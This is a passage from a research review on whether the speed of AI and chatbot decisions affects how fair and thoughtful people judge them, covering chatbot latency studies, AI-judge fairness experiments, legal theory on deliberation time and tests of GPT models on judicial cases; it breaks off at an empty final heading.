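Both lines of research predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, and used algorithms that returned a forecast or a simple judgment. A chatbot writes in sentences and usually displays its words as it produces them, which people may regard as closer to human thought. Two papers from 2026 suggest that people interpret a chatbot's timing differently from that of the earlier algorithms.

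Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 American adults do three short tasks with a chatbot, such as inventing a slogan or advising a coworker who struggled to focus at home. The same model wrote the replies for all three groups, but the first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The rest followed at the same pace for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11) did. They also rated the replies a quarter of a point less useful than the 9-second group did.

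Delaying the chatbot's replies did not detectably affect how much people trusted it or how often they asked it something. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and about 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits. One person in the 20-second group wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off". A few seconds' delay made the chatbot seem slightly more thoughtful, but increasing the wait from 9 to 20 seconds did not add to this effect.

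Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a much larger group of people outside the laboratory. France's Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models, compare the answers side by side and can vote for one or call a tie. In March 2026 the site began reusing stored answers to repeated questions to save money. A random draw decided whether a visitor saw a stored answer or a new one, which unfolded on screen as the model wrote it. The developers had meant the stored answers to unfold at a similar pace, but a software flaw made them appear almost at once. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of questions.

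When visitors to compar:IA picked a winner between a stored answer, which appeared instantly, and a new one, they chose the stored answer only 22% of the time. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question and found that instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by about 26 percentage points. The designers of compar:IA had expected visitors to find faster answers more fluent or reliable.

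Some stored texts had appeared instantly to some visitors and gradually to others, and 265 of them had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, these texts won 57% of decisive votes when they unfolded gradually but only 29% when they appeared instantly. In labels attached to their votes, visitors called the instant version of the same text superficial or incorrect more often, and complete less often. Excluding questions whose answers depend on the date barely changed the penalty for instant display, so stale answers do not explain it.

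The result partly challenges the difficulty explanation. Many of the repeated questions were easy, such as asking for the capital of France, and nobody should expect a machine to need time for those. If visitors had judged speed only by whether it suited the task, instant answers to these questions should have done well. The penalty was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), which fits the explanation if long answers go with harder questions. But the estimate for short answers was imprecise, and a separate test found no clear trend with length.

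Once the text had begun to appear, a longer wait did not detectably make people prefer an answer. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new, using busy periods at the AI providers to find answers that had slowed down for reasons unrelated to the question. They estimated that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning the vote by between -5.4 and +1.4 points, which rules out a large reward for slowness. Each doubling of the wait also lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%, an effect the votes did not capture.

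### The labor illusion

Research on ordinary websites anticipated this combination of results. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating sites, *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people can prefer a site that makes them wait to one that returns identical results instantly, if the slower site shows signs of working for them, as a travel site might by listing the airlines it is searching. The labor illusion is the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible.

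According to Chen and colleagues' account of the experiments, showing the search made people value the service more, but changing the number of sites it searched did not. At every wait length from 10 to 60 seconds, people valued a service that displayed its work more than one that did not, though they tended to value the displayed work less as the wait grew.

Chatbot users may take text that appears gradually as a sign of work. That would explain why visitors to the French site rated text lower when it arrived all at once, but did not rate it higher when it took longer to arrive. But gradual text may also just be easier to follow, and readers who get a full page at once may skim it and miss the good parts. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they propose an experiment that would tell half the readers that software sets the pace of the text, regardless of how much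 work the model did. If the penalty for instant text shrank among those readers, people were inferring effort from the pace. If it stayed the same, ease of reading would be the better explanation.

The two chatbot papers' findings on slowness are compatible. Tan's team delayed the first word and kept the pace of writing constant, whereas busy servers on the French site lengthened the total time to the last word. Answers on that site typically took 20 seconds to finish, so many visitors may already have waited past the point at which extra seconds stopped helping in Tan's experiment. But the two sets of timings measure different parts of the wait, so they cannot be combined to find the best length for a pause.

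### How a 4-second refusal might look

People seem to judge a decider more favorably for taking time when they can see that time as work and think the task needs it. A sales forecast looks like arithmetic, so taking longer does not improve people's view of an algorithm and may suggest a fault. Advice about a career looks more like judgment, so a reply after 2 seconds can seem slightly shallow. Tan and colleagues did not ask how hard people thought the tasks were for the chatbot, so applying the difficulty explanation to chatbots is an inference.

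A system might refuse a woman's disability claim in 4 seconds. If it tells her by letter a week later, she won't see how fast it decided. But if a full-page refusal fills the screen after she presses "submit" on a website, she sees something like the stored answers on compar:IA, and the research suggests that she will think less of the reasons given, even if they are good.

Her reaction should also depend on what the system is deciding. A computer can easily check whether her income is below a limit, so a long pause would make her wonder whether the website had crashed. If she thinks it is hard for a machine to judge whether her back pain prevents her from working, 4 seconds will seem too short for that decision. The speed may not bother her if she thinks a machine can weigh medical evidence as easily as it adds up figures. An agency that wanted to predict complaints could start by asking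 claimants which parts of a ruling they think are difficult for its software.

People can also trust a slow decision more when the extra time could not have improved it. In the forecasting experiments that varied difficulty, the hard forecasts were hard because only one or two useful facts were available, yet participants still trusted slow forecasts more than quick ones. Similarly, the woman might accept a refusal more readily if the system seemed to spend a minute on her file, even though the file would still lack her doctor's letter. An agency could exploit this by adding a pause for show, which raises a separate ethical problem.

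These reactions may change with experience. In the football study, people became harsher toward a slow algorithm after repeated contact with it, and Tan and colleagues suggest that people may stop assuming fast replies are shallow as they learn what the models can do.

The participants in these studies were not subject to a ruling. They rated forecasts they could ignore, rated answers they could replace by asking again, or judged fictional people. Only the football study paid participants according to how well they chose. In the studies of machines, participants were asked whether a prediction seemed accurate, whether an answer seemed thoughtful, or which of two answers was better. None were asked whether the machine had treated someone fairly or had the right to decide.

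That difference could change the effect of speed in either direction. People who lose have a motive to look for signs of carelessness, and a processing time of 4 seconds is an obvious one. A claimant also cares whether anyone considered what she said, which matters little to someone choosing a football forecast, so she might object to a quick refusal even if she would accept an equally quick forecast. But she could also be so shocked at losing her benefits, or so angry that a machine decided at all, that she hardly reacts to the timing. Experiments in which an AI judge rules on a case are closer to her situation because they ask people about fairness.

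## Are AI judges seen as less fair because they are fast?

In most experiments, people rate an AI judge as less fair than a human judge. Speed is one possible reason, but hardly any of the researchers told participants how long either judge took. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) reported the largest of these experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and named the lower fairness rating for procedures decided by AI the human-AI fairness gap.

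### John Smith loses

In September 2020, researchers recruited 1,710 Americans, chosen to match the national population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who always lost his case. In one version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he receives the maximum sentence after pleading guilty to manslaughter over the death of a bank teller, who had a heart attack while he robbed her.

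The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing before an AI judge, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and how a different fact would have changed the result. Participants read that both kinds of judge were highly accurate, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

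On average, people rated the AI judge 0.466 points less fair than the human judge. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 and interpretability raised them by 0.305. The type of case mattered more than any of these. With a human judge, the refund procedure averaged about 3.6 and the sentencing procedure about 5.0, perhaps because people distrust private arbitration, which handled the refund.

The gap was about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. If people disliked AI judges mainly for being hasty, they should mind them more when the decision is about ten extra years in prison than when it is about a refund for a smudge. The estimates rise in that order, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

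### What a hearing and a clear decision are worth

The first experiment left open whether a hearing helps an AI judge as much as it helps a human one. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference. The AI judge scored 0.578 points lower than the human judge on fairness. A hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability added 0.295, for a total of 0.582, almost exactly the size of the gap. An AI judge that offers a hearing and decides by a method the defendant can follow should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither. The researchers call this algorithmic offsetting.

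Those figures average over both kinds of judge, and the safeguards helped the AI judge slightly less than the human one. A hearing added 0.355 for the human judge and 0.226 for the AI judge, while interpretability added 0.342 and 0.261 respectively. The AI judge's two gains total 0.487. It trailed the human judge by 0.516 among participants who read that there was no hearing, and by 0.541 among those who read that the decision was not interpretable, so by this count the two safeguards together seem to fall just short of offsetting either gap.

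However, neither of those gaps compares a human judge and an AI judge who both offered no hearing and no interpretable decision. About half of the participants in the no-hearing comparison read about an interpretable decision, which helped the human judge by 0.081 more than the AI judge. Subtracting half of 0.081 from 0.516 leaves about 0.476, and subtracting half of 0.129 from 0.541 leaves the same figure. The AI judge's gain of 0.487 exceeds that gap by about 0.01. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found no significant difference when they directly compared an AI judge with both safeguards to a human judge with neither.

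The table gives the average ratings these estimates imply for the bail case, assuming the effects of the two safeguards add together.

| What the judge offered | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Interpretable decision only | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5.1 | 4.4 |

A human judge who offers both safeguards still scores about 0.7 points higher on perceived fairness than an AI judge that does the same. The safeguards therefore make up for the AI's disadvantage only where the human procedure is poor, as it is for the disability claimant whose officer spends 15 minutes on her file and never hears from her. An AI system that heard her and decided by a method she could follow would probably seem about as fair as that officer.

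The safeguards may also help an AI judge less than the bail experiment suggests. In the three-case experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.47 and the AI judge's by 0.13. The difference in each experiment could be due to chance, but the hearing helped the human judge more in both. Still, a hearing before a machine had some effect, which is notable. The researchers point to older studies in which people were polite to computers, for example by rating a computer more gently when that computer asked for the rating.

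Because hearings take time, participants may have assumed that an AI judge that listens to the defendant spends longer on the case, and some of the gain from a hearing could come from that assumption. The experiment also does not show whether people would find an hour-long hearing followed by a 4-second ruling as fair as one followed by an hour of deliberation.

### Thoroughness and the clock

To find out why people rated the AI judge lower, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked participants in the bail experiment whether the judge considered all the relevant facts, whether the judge understood John's perspective, how often such a judge would be right, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to put his arguments. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. For example, perceived accuracy would account for the whole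 gap if people who held the same view of a judge's accuracy gave human and AI judges the same fairness rating.

Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness (attention to all the relevant facts) for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0%, and voice for 2.0%. The researchers conclude that the gap depends more on "hard" beliefs about the quality of the decision than on "soft" ones about human contact, and that it might shrink or even reverse where people can see that an algorithm is more accurate.

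Speed could affect fairness ratings by changing these beliefs, most likely the belief that the judge was thorough. People who hear that a judge ruled in 4 seconds may doubt that the judge read the whole file. Speed is weaker evidence about whether the judge understood John, and no evidence about whether John had a chance to speak before the ruling. Speed might also lower perceived accuracy, if people think hasty judges make more mistakes.

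The analysis also gives a rough idea of how much speed could matter. The total gap in fairness ratings was 0.594 points, of which 0.162 passed through perceived thoroughness. If speed were the only reason participants thought the AI judge less thorough, and it lowered fairness ratings in no other way, it would account for those 0.162 points, a little over a quarter of the gap. Adding the whole effect of perceived accuracy would raise this to 0.34. Both figures probably overstate these effects of speed, since people have other reasons to doubt a machine's thoroughness. For example, earlier research found that people expect algorithms to ignore what is unusual about their case. But speed might also lower fairness ratings directly, by seeming disrespectful, and neither figure includes that effect.

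The mediation estimates need more caution than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned the type of judge but could not randomly assign beliefs about thoroughness, so they had to assume that nothing else influenced both those beliefs and the fairness ratings. They controlled for general trust in legal authorities but acknowledge that the assumption is strong and cannot be verified. Participants also rated fairness before answering the other questions, so someone who had just called the procedure unfair could have rated it as less thorough to be consistent.

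Speed is hard to blame, mainly because the stories included no decision times. Some participants may have imagined the algorithm ruling instantly and the judge taking hours, while others may not have thought about time at all.

### Fast, cheap and less trusted

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) did ask what people assume about speed. In experiments with 608 and 1,214 Americans, participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and read that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would handle the case. They rated the judge's fairness, impartiality, trustworthiness and predictability, which the researchers combined into a nine-point measure of trust. They also rated how fast and how expensive the judge would be.

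Participants expected the algorithm to be faster than the human judge, rating its speed 7.24 out of 9 against 5.70 in the first experiment and 7.12 against 5.84 in the second. They also expected it to be cheaper. Yet they trusted the human judge more, by 6.64 to 5.71 and then by 6.58 to 5.65. The gap was larger in their willingness to submit the divorce to the local court. On an 11-point scale, the human judge scored 8.39 and the algorithm 5.61 in the first experiment, and 8.30 and 5.36 in the second. People may therefore assume that an algorithm is fast without being told, and the value they place on speed does not make up for their other doubts.

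This does not mean that the assumed speed caused the distrust, because people might distrust algorithms for reasons unrelated to speed. Yalcin and colleagues did not investigate how beliefs about speed affected the choice to go to court. Their data are public, so someone could check whether the participants who thought the algorithm fastest also trusted it least. Even that would be weak evidence, because people who know more about computers might both expect more speed and trust the result more.

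Another part of the experiments is evidence against haste as the main cause. The researchers gave each participant one of three divorce cases: a simple one, one with technical complications such as a mortgage and unequal shares of property, or one with emotional complications such as a spouse's mental health problems. Participants rated the technical and emotional cases as equally complex. In the second experiment, they expected a human judge to take longer over either of these than over the simple case, but expected the algorithm to be about equally fast in all three.

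Only emotional complications reduced participants' trust in the algorithm. If participants had objected to it deciding difficult cases quickly, the other kind of complication should have reduced their trust too. A better explanation is that they doubted a machine could handle feelings, however long it took. The effect was small, though, and participants could have thought that emotional matters need time in a way that mortgages do not.

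### How much of the decision a machine makes

Sharing decisions between people and machines changes both who decides and how long people spend deciding. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about the allocation of police patrols, school admissions and the placement of refugees in towns where they were likely to find work. Participants did not learn the outcome of any individual case. Each read about one of four arrangements: a human official deciding alone, an official who always did a full analysis in addition to the algorithm's, an official who usually relied on the algorithm, or an algorithm that nobody could overrule.

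All four arrangements scored above the midpoint of a seven-point fairness scale. The official who always worked through the case alongside the algorithm scored highest, at 5.20. The official working alone scored 4.89, the official who usually followed the algorithm 4.84, and the algorithm alone 4.64. The gap between the official alone and the algorithm alone was 0.25 points, about half of what Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found. It might be smaller partly because there was no losing party, or because the cases involved administration rather than courts.

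Participants rated an official who usually followed the algorithm about as fair as one who analyzed every case in depth, even though the first would have spent little or no time on most cases. If haste by itself lowered ratings much, the difference should have been clearer. But participants may not have worked out how much time the official saved by following the algorithm. The ranking could also support the view that people value the time officials spend, since the arrangement with the most work by officials came first and the one with none came last.

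Perceived accuracy explained part of the advantage of having an official and an algorithm both analyze the case. It did not explain the penalty for the algorithm alone, which participants rated about as accurate as the official but still less fair. This conflicts with the bail experiment, where perceived accuracy accounted for more than a quarter of the fairness gap. The two studies asked about accuracy differently, and the bail experiment did so after John had lost. If the disagreement is real, an agency that published proof of its system's accuracy would reduce the gap in some settings but not others.

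Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found much the same ranking for legal decisions in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. They showed 264 people a legal decision and varied what participants learned about its source. Participants rated an AI judge's decisions as less fair than a human judge's, both in how the judge reached them and in how the judge treated the parties. They rated decisions made jointly by a person and an AI system much like a human judge's. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the joint and human decisions.

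Participants in these experiments reacted to a description of the official's role and could not observe whether the official read the file, so the results don't show that merely adding a person to an automated process restores its legitimacy. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, participants read that the official always did a full analysis, which implies that the official had enough time for each case as well as responsibility for it. An agency whose officer has 4 seconds per claim could not honestly promise a full analysis.

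The fairness gap is not universal and depends partly on who is asked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list several studies in which algorithms did as well as people or better. German students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than those by a committee. Another study found that public employees preferred an algorithm for simple tasks and a person for complex ones that are hard to quantify.

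Bruder, Helmig and Sievert (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making in public e-services and its influence on citizens' legitimacy perceptions*, had 1,214 German participants choose between online public services of varying quality and found no systematic difference in perceived legitimacy between an algorithm and a human official. Machines are fast at all of these tasks, so if speed alone made decisions seem unfair, people should have rated algorithms below humans in every study. The public employees' preferences fit the idea that people want more thought for harder decisions, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that people trust machines with simple tasks.

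### What people give up for a better system

When people have to choose between automated systems, they weigh results heavily. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in Britain, in which participants chose between systems whose features varied, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The systems processed immigration visas and local parking permits, and all of them combined AI with human administrators.

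More human involvement generally made people more willing to accept a system but had less effect on how fair they thought it was. Acceptance and perceived fairness both rose with higher accuracy, a way to appeal, more transparency, lower cost, no sharing of personal data and no involvement of private companies. The researchers had expected a human role to make up for weaknesses such as poor accuracy, but found little evidence that it did. When the parking officials had substantial discretion, participants preferred to limit the human role. The researchers do not report the effect of speed.

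*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two similar studies with more than 3,000 Germans, who chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries and, in the second study, skin cancer. Participants were willing to give up transparency, and a say for affected groups in the design, for small gains in effectiveness. The studies defined effectiveness as the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the algorithm catches, so this trade-off did not involve speed. The researchers excluded participants who averaged less than five seconds per choice, reasoning that they had probably not taken the task seriously.

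These preferences may not carry over to someone with a claim at stake. A resident choosing a burglary algorithm benefits from every extra burglary it predicts and is unlikely to be watched by the police because of its mistakes. A claimant cares mostly about her own case, which a system that is right 95% of the time could still get wrong. She has more reason than the average citizen to want a way to challenge the result.

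A British experiment by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, comes closest to testing speed. They showed 1,198 people descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some participants read how people do the work, and others read how AI could do it better. Three further groups read the same praise of AI followed by one of three warnings: that the state could no longer manage without the system, that citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could examine how it worked.

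Unlike the other researchers, Wuttke's team gave some specific times. In the tax example, the AI system analyzed a whole return in seconds. In the welfare example, officials often took four to six weeks to process a standard application, while the AI system reviewed the documents within minutes and often approved straightforward cases within 24 hours. The bail example mentioned faster hearings but gave no figures.

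The praise raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control over government decisions from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Adding any of the three warnings raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human officials. The researchers call this danger "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for using more AI until people notice what they have given up.

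The experiment doesn't show that speed caused either the rise in trust or the loss of perceived control. The AI descriptions combined time savings with lower costs, fewer errors, or more consistent decisions, and they also replaced people with a machine. Any of these changes could have affected the ratings. The trust measure also included speed, since one of its two questions was whether people can trust the government to make "quick and good decisions". A participant who had just read about faster refunds could agree more strongly without thinking the government any fairer. Trust rose and perceived control fell in all three examples, including bail, where participants got no figures. This is weak evidence that the stated times were not essential.

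The warning that citizens could hardly challenge decisions came closest to describing a fast system with slow checks. In the tax version, staff cuts left officials with so many machine-made assessments that they approved most without review, and citizens had to go to court to get a person to look at an objection. People reacted badly to this description, although they had read the same promises of quick service. But the warning combined several faults, so it is unclear how much they were reacting to the rubber-stamping and how much to the expensive route to a human reviewer.

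### The missing experiment

None of these researchers varied an adjudicator's processing time alone. Wuttke and colleagues gave times in two of their three examples, but the times changed whenever the decider did. Yalcin and colleagues measured how fast people expected each judge to be. In the experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia and by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, participants could only assume that the machine was quick. There seems to be no published experiment in which people rated the fairness of the same AI ruling with different stated decision times.

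A simple experiment could test whether people see AI judges as less fair because they assume the decisions are instant. Participants would read that an AI system refused a disability claim, with the same evidence, reasons and one-week wait for the letter in every case. Some would be told that the system spent 4 seconds on the claim, some 15 minutes and some two hours, while a fourth group would be told nothing about time. If the fourth group gave about the same fairness ratings as the 4-second group, and the slower rulings were rated fairer, people in the earlier experiments were probably assuming an instant decision and rating it lower for that reason. If all four groups gave similar ratings, the fairness gap would need another explanation.

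Comparing these results with a human judge is harder, because participants are unlikely to believe that a person read a medical file in 4 seconds. The researchers could compare an officer who spends 5 minutes on the file with one who spends two hours, and test whether the extra time makes a machine seem fairer to the same extent as a person. The forecasting experiments suggest that it may not, since people generally judged slower algorithms less favorably. The researchers would therefore also need to tell participants what the system did with the time, such as checking the claim against each rule or testing the arguments on both sides.

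Researchers should vary the case too, from a simple income check to a judgment about back pain, and have half of the participants read about an approval. They could also ask whether participants would accept the ruling or appeal it, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than a fairness rating alone.

In the French chatbot study by Chen and colleagues, visitors judged identical text differently depending on how it appeared on the screen. An experiment on decision speed could have some participants submit a mock claim and watch the refusal arrive after 4 seconds or several minutes, while others read a story describing the same delays. If only those who watched the refusal arrive objected to the speed, an agency could avoid most of the reaction by sending its decisions by post.

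Judging by the spread of ratings in the bail experiment, researchers would need about 2,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 points, the amount that speed could contribute through thoroughness. Testing four versions of one refusal would take about 8,000 participants. Their fees would total £7,200 at the £0.90 each that Wuttke's team paid for a survey lasting six and a half minutes.

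## Leaving perception aside, does a fair decision need time?

A 4-second refusal could be unfair even if nobody minded it. Several legal theorists have argued that deciding a case properly takes time, though most were not writing about machines. Their arguments support preserving different intervals, and few support preserving processing time, the interval that automation shortens most directly.

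### Proofs and arguments

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished ways of settling a matter by how the people affected take part. Voters take part in an election by voting, and the parties to a contract by bargaining. Fuller argued that the parties to a case take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication.

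Fuller considered the objection that adjudication depends on having a judge, whatever the parties do. On this view, a litigant can appear before a judge and offer no argument, or even agree to have the case decided by a throw of the dice. Fuller answered that agricultural fairs and art exhibitions also have impartial judges, but those judges do not adjudicate, because the competitors have no right to argue a case before them.

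On this argument, a ruling is a proper adjudication only if the person affected could first present proofs and arguments. Preparing these takes time, so a ruling made before she has had that time is not a proper adjudication, even if it is correct.

This is an argument for the response window, which the woman claiming a disability benefit needs to get her doctor's letter. Once the letter has arrived, the argument sets no minimum time for the decision, but the decider must be open to what she sent. Fuller thought a hearing lost its meaning if the judge had taken a bribe, and became a sham if the judge ruled on grounds that nobody had argued. An officer with 4 seconds for a 200-page file cannot read the arguments in it, so she cannot be open to them. Human deciders therefore need processing time, but only to consider the arguments, and a machine that reads faster needs less of it.

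Some slow decisions also fail Fuller's test. The officer's refusal after 60 days fails it because the woman had no more part in that decision than in the machine's.

### Thoughtfulness

In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says he thinks that ordinary people who demand the rule of law mostly want fair procedures, including a tribunal that listens to arguments and responds to them, rather than the clear and predictable rules that formal accounts emphasize. In *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2023) prefers thoughtfulness to rote rule-following, even if that means some vagueness. *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, adds that Waldron sees the modern rule of law as depending on standards such as reasonableness as much as on rules, and as expressing a commitment to the dignity of human agency.

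His argument starts from the premise that nobody can apply a standard mechanically. Someone has to judge whether a person's conduct was reasonable. Because the person being judged is an agent with her own view of what she did, she is entitled to have the decider take that view seriously. A system that only matches facts to rules therefore fails her wherever the law uses a standard.

This seems to defend processing time, but only because people need time to think. If a machine could weigh the arguments about whether back pain makes it unreasonable to expect the woman to work in 4 seconds, people's need for time would be no reason to prefer that it take an hour. One could still claim that the thinking must be human, and the publisher's summary of the book does describe thoughtfulness as human intelligence intervening in the application of law. But someone who holds that view should object just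 as much to a machine that takes a week.

A defender of slow decisions could argue instead that spending time on a case is a form of respect. An official who gives up an afternoon for a stranger's file shows that the stranger's case matters. This argument defends processing time for its own sake, but only when a person is deciding. Making a machine take two hours longer only makes the claimant wait, because the machine gives up nothing.

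### The gap before enforcement

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Laurence Diver, a legal scholar who has worked with her, are the theorists who write most directly about computers. Hildebrandt's *Code-driven Law* (2020) and Diver's *Digisprudence* (2022) concern rules that software enforces automatically, for example by disabling a leased car when a payment is late. Diver lists code's immediate effect among the features that can make it illegitimate.

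One argument that fair decisions need time starts from the fact that written law needs interpretation, and people can disagree about the interpretation. To contest it, they need time before the rule is enforced. Self-executing code removes that time, because its programmers settle the interpretation in advance and the program acts as soon as its conditions are met. A driver whose bank made an error can find her car disabled before anyone has heard her explanation. The argument concludes that law's delays protect people, and that a system without them removes part of what makes legal power acceptable.

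This argument supports both the response window and a delay between the ruling and the moment it takes effect, which none of the five times quite captures. An agency can stop a benefit 4 seconds after opening the file, or it can rule in 4 seconds and keep paying for another 30 days. If it keeps paying, the woman can object while she still has an income, whereas stopping the benefit immediately could leave her without one for the whole correction time.

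The argument is weaker against language models, which interpret a rule's text anew in each case and so do not depend on one reading that a programmer fixed years earlier. Hildebrandt separately objects that systems that learn from past data project the past onto new cases. That is a reason to worry about what a system has learned, but not about how fast it rules.

### Thirty days in Antwerp

If judges need processing time to rule well, longer deliberation should produce better rulings. *The Duration of Judicial Deliberation* (Bielen, Marneffe and colleagues, 2016) tests whether this holds in 631 contract and construction cases from the civil court in Antwerp, Belgium. It measures deliberation as the number of days between the last hearing and the verdict. The parties can add nothing during that period, so the study separates the judge's time from theirs better than most.

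Deliberation took about 30 days on average, compared with 475 days between the filing of a case and the start of deliberation. An extra 14 days of deliberation was associated with an 11% lower chance that a higher court would overturn the verdict, after the researchers controlled for the judge, the length of the written arguments and other signs of difficulty. This estimate rests on only 92 appealed cases, of which higher courts overturned about 33. Longer deliberation had no detectable effect on whether anyone appealed. Cases went to judges largely at random, but the time judges took was not random, so the slower verdicts may have differed in ways that the court's files did not record.

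The study also counted calendar days, not hours of work. Both sides' final written arguments came to 17 pages on average, which a judge could read within an hour, yet judges issued many verdicts close to the 30-day legal deadline, so they must have spent most of the interval on other cases. An extra fortnight may have let a judge return to a draft and notice a mistake, but a machine can recheck its draft within seconds. The result is a reason not to rush human judges, but it provides little evidence about how long software should take.

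### Justice delayed

Delay can itself be unjust. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a fair and public hearing "within a reasonable time" when a tribunal decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. In *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights applied this to a claim for a disability allowance and held that the proceedings had taken too long. What counts as reasonable depends on how complex the case is, how the parties and the authorities behaved, and what the claimant stands to lose.

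Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a maximum for waiting time but no minimum for processing time. It also protects the response window by guaranteeing anyone charged with a crime adequate time to prepare a defense. In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), a Swiss judge had said during public deliberations that he had not had time to read the whole file. The European Court held that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' arguments and evidence, but did not prescribe how long that should take. It found no violation because nothing showed that the judges had failed to examine the appeal properly.

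*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm's Blog, 2026) is a speech from a media law debate. It is jokingly credited to the AI model Claude, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, and may not represent her own views. The speech cites a backlog of 80,000 cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, and waits of three to five years for some trials. It argues that AI could clear the backlog.

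Faster rulings alone would save little time where most of the delay comes before deliberation. In Antwerp, a judge who announced every verdict at the end of the last hearing would have saved 30 days out of about 505. To save much more, an AI system would also have to shorten the earlier stages, which include the time the parties have to make their case. The gain is greater where cases queue because officials have too little time to open files, as in the benefits example.

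### Judges with an hour to decide

The case for speed is stronger if human deliberation is unreliable. The debating speech cites a well-known study in which parole boards were more generous after lunch, with a footnote that other researchers dispute it. Posner and Saran (2026) offer better evidence in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

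The judges had to decide a military chief's appeal against his conviction for aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward the crimes. Some judges got a precedent that supported the conviction, and others got one that supported reversing it. Depending on the version of the case, the defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war should have had no bearing on the legal question.

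The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o, run 100 times, showed the opposite pattern: the precedent affected its decisions, but the man's repentance had no significant effect. When the precedent supported convicting the repentant man, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas only about 40% of the judges did. But when the precedent favored reversal, it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, by the study's regression estimates. The researchers suspect a bias toward affirming lower courts.

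The judges' time limit complicates this comparison. They had an hour, but the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, which would take nearly 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. GPT-4o received a summary because the full text exceeded its length limit. The judges may have relied on sympathy partly because they could not study the law. If so, the experiment is also evidence that people decide badly in a hurry. Real judges often have more time, though few have as much as they want.

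In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary case. The model had to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident, a task 61 federal judges had already done within 50 minutes. Nebraska law would give the injured passenger $750,000 for pain and suffering, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. Sympathy for either party did not explain the judges' choices.

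Posner and Saran do not conclude that the machine is the better judge. Law students given the war crimes case also followed precedent more closely than the judges did, and few people would want students as judges. Judges who bend a rule may be preventing an absurd result, and in some versions of the accident case the law was a flexible standard that gave them discretion. That defense is plausible for the war crimes case but less convincing for the accident case, where the judges' rulings looked close to random. Newer models were not all consistent either. In the war crimes case, sympathy affected several of them, and one was harsher toward the repentant defendant.

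The experiments show that a machine does not need hours to follow the law in cases like these. Waldron asks whether a judge should do more than follow the law. That question has nothing to do with speed, and the experiments do not resolve it.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

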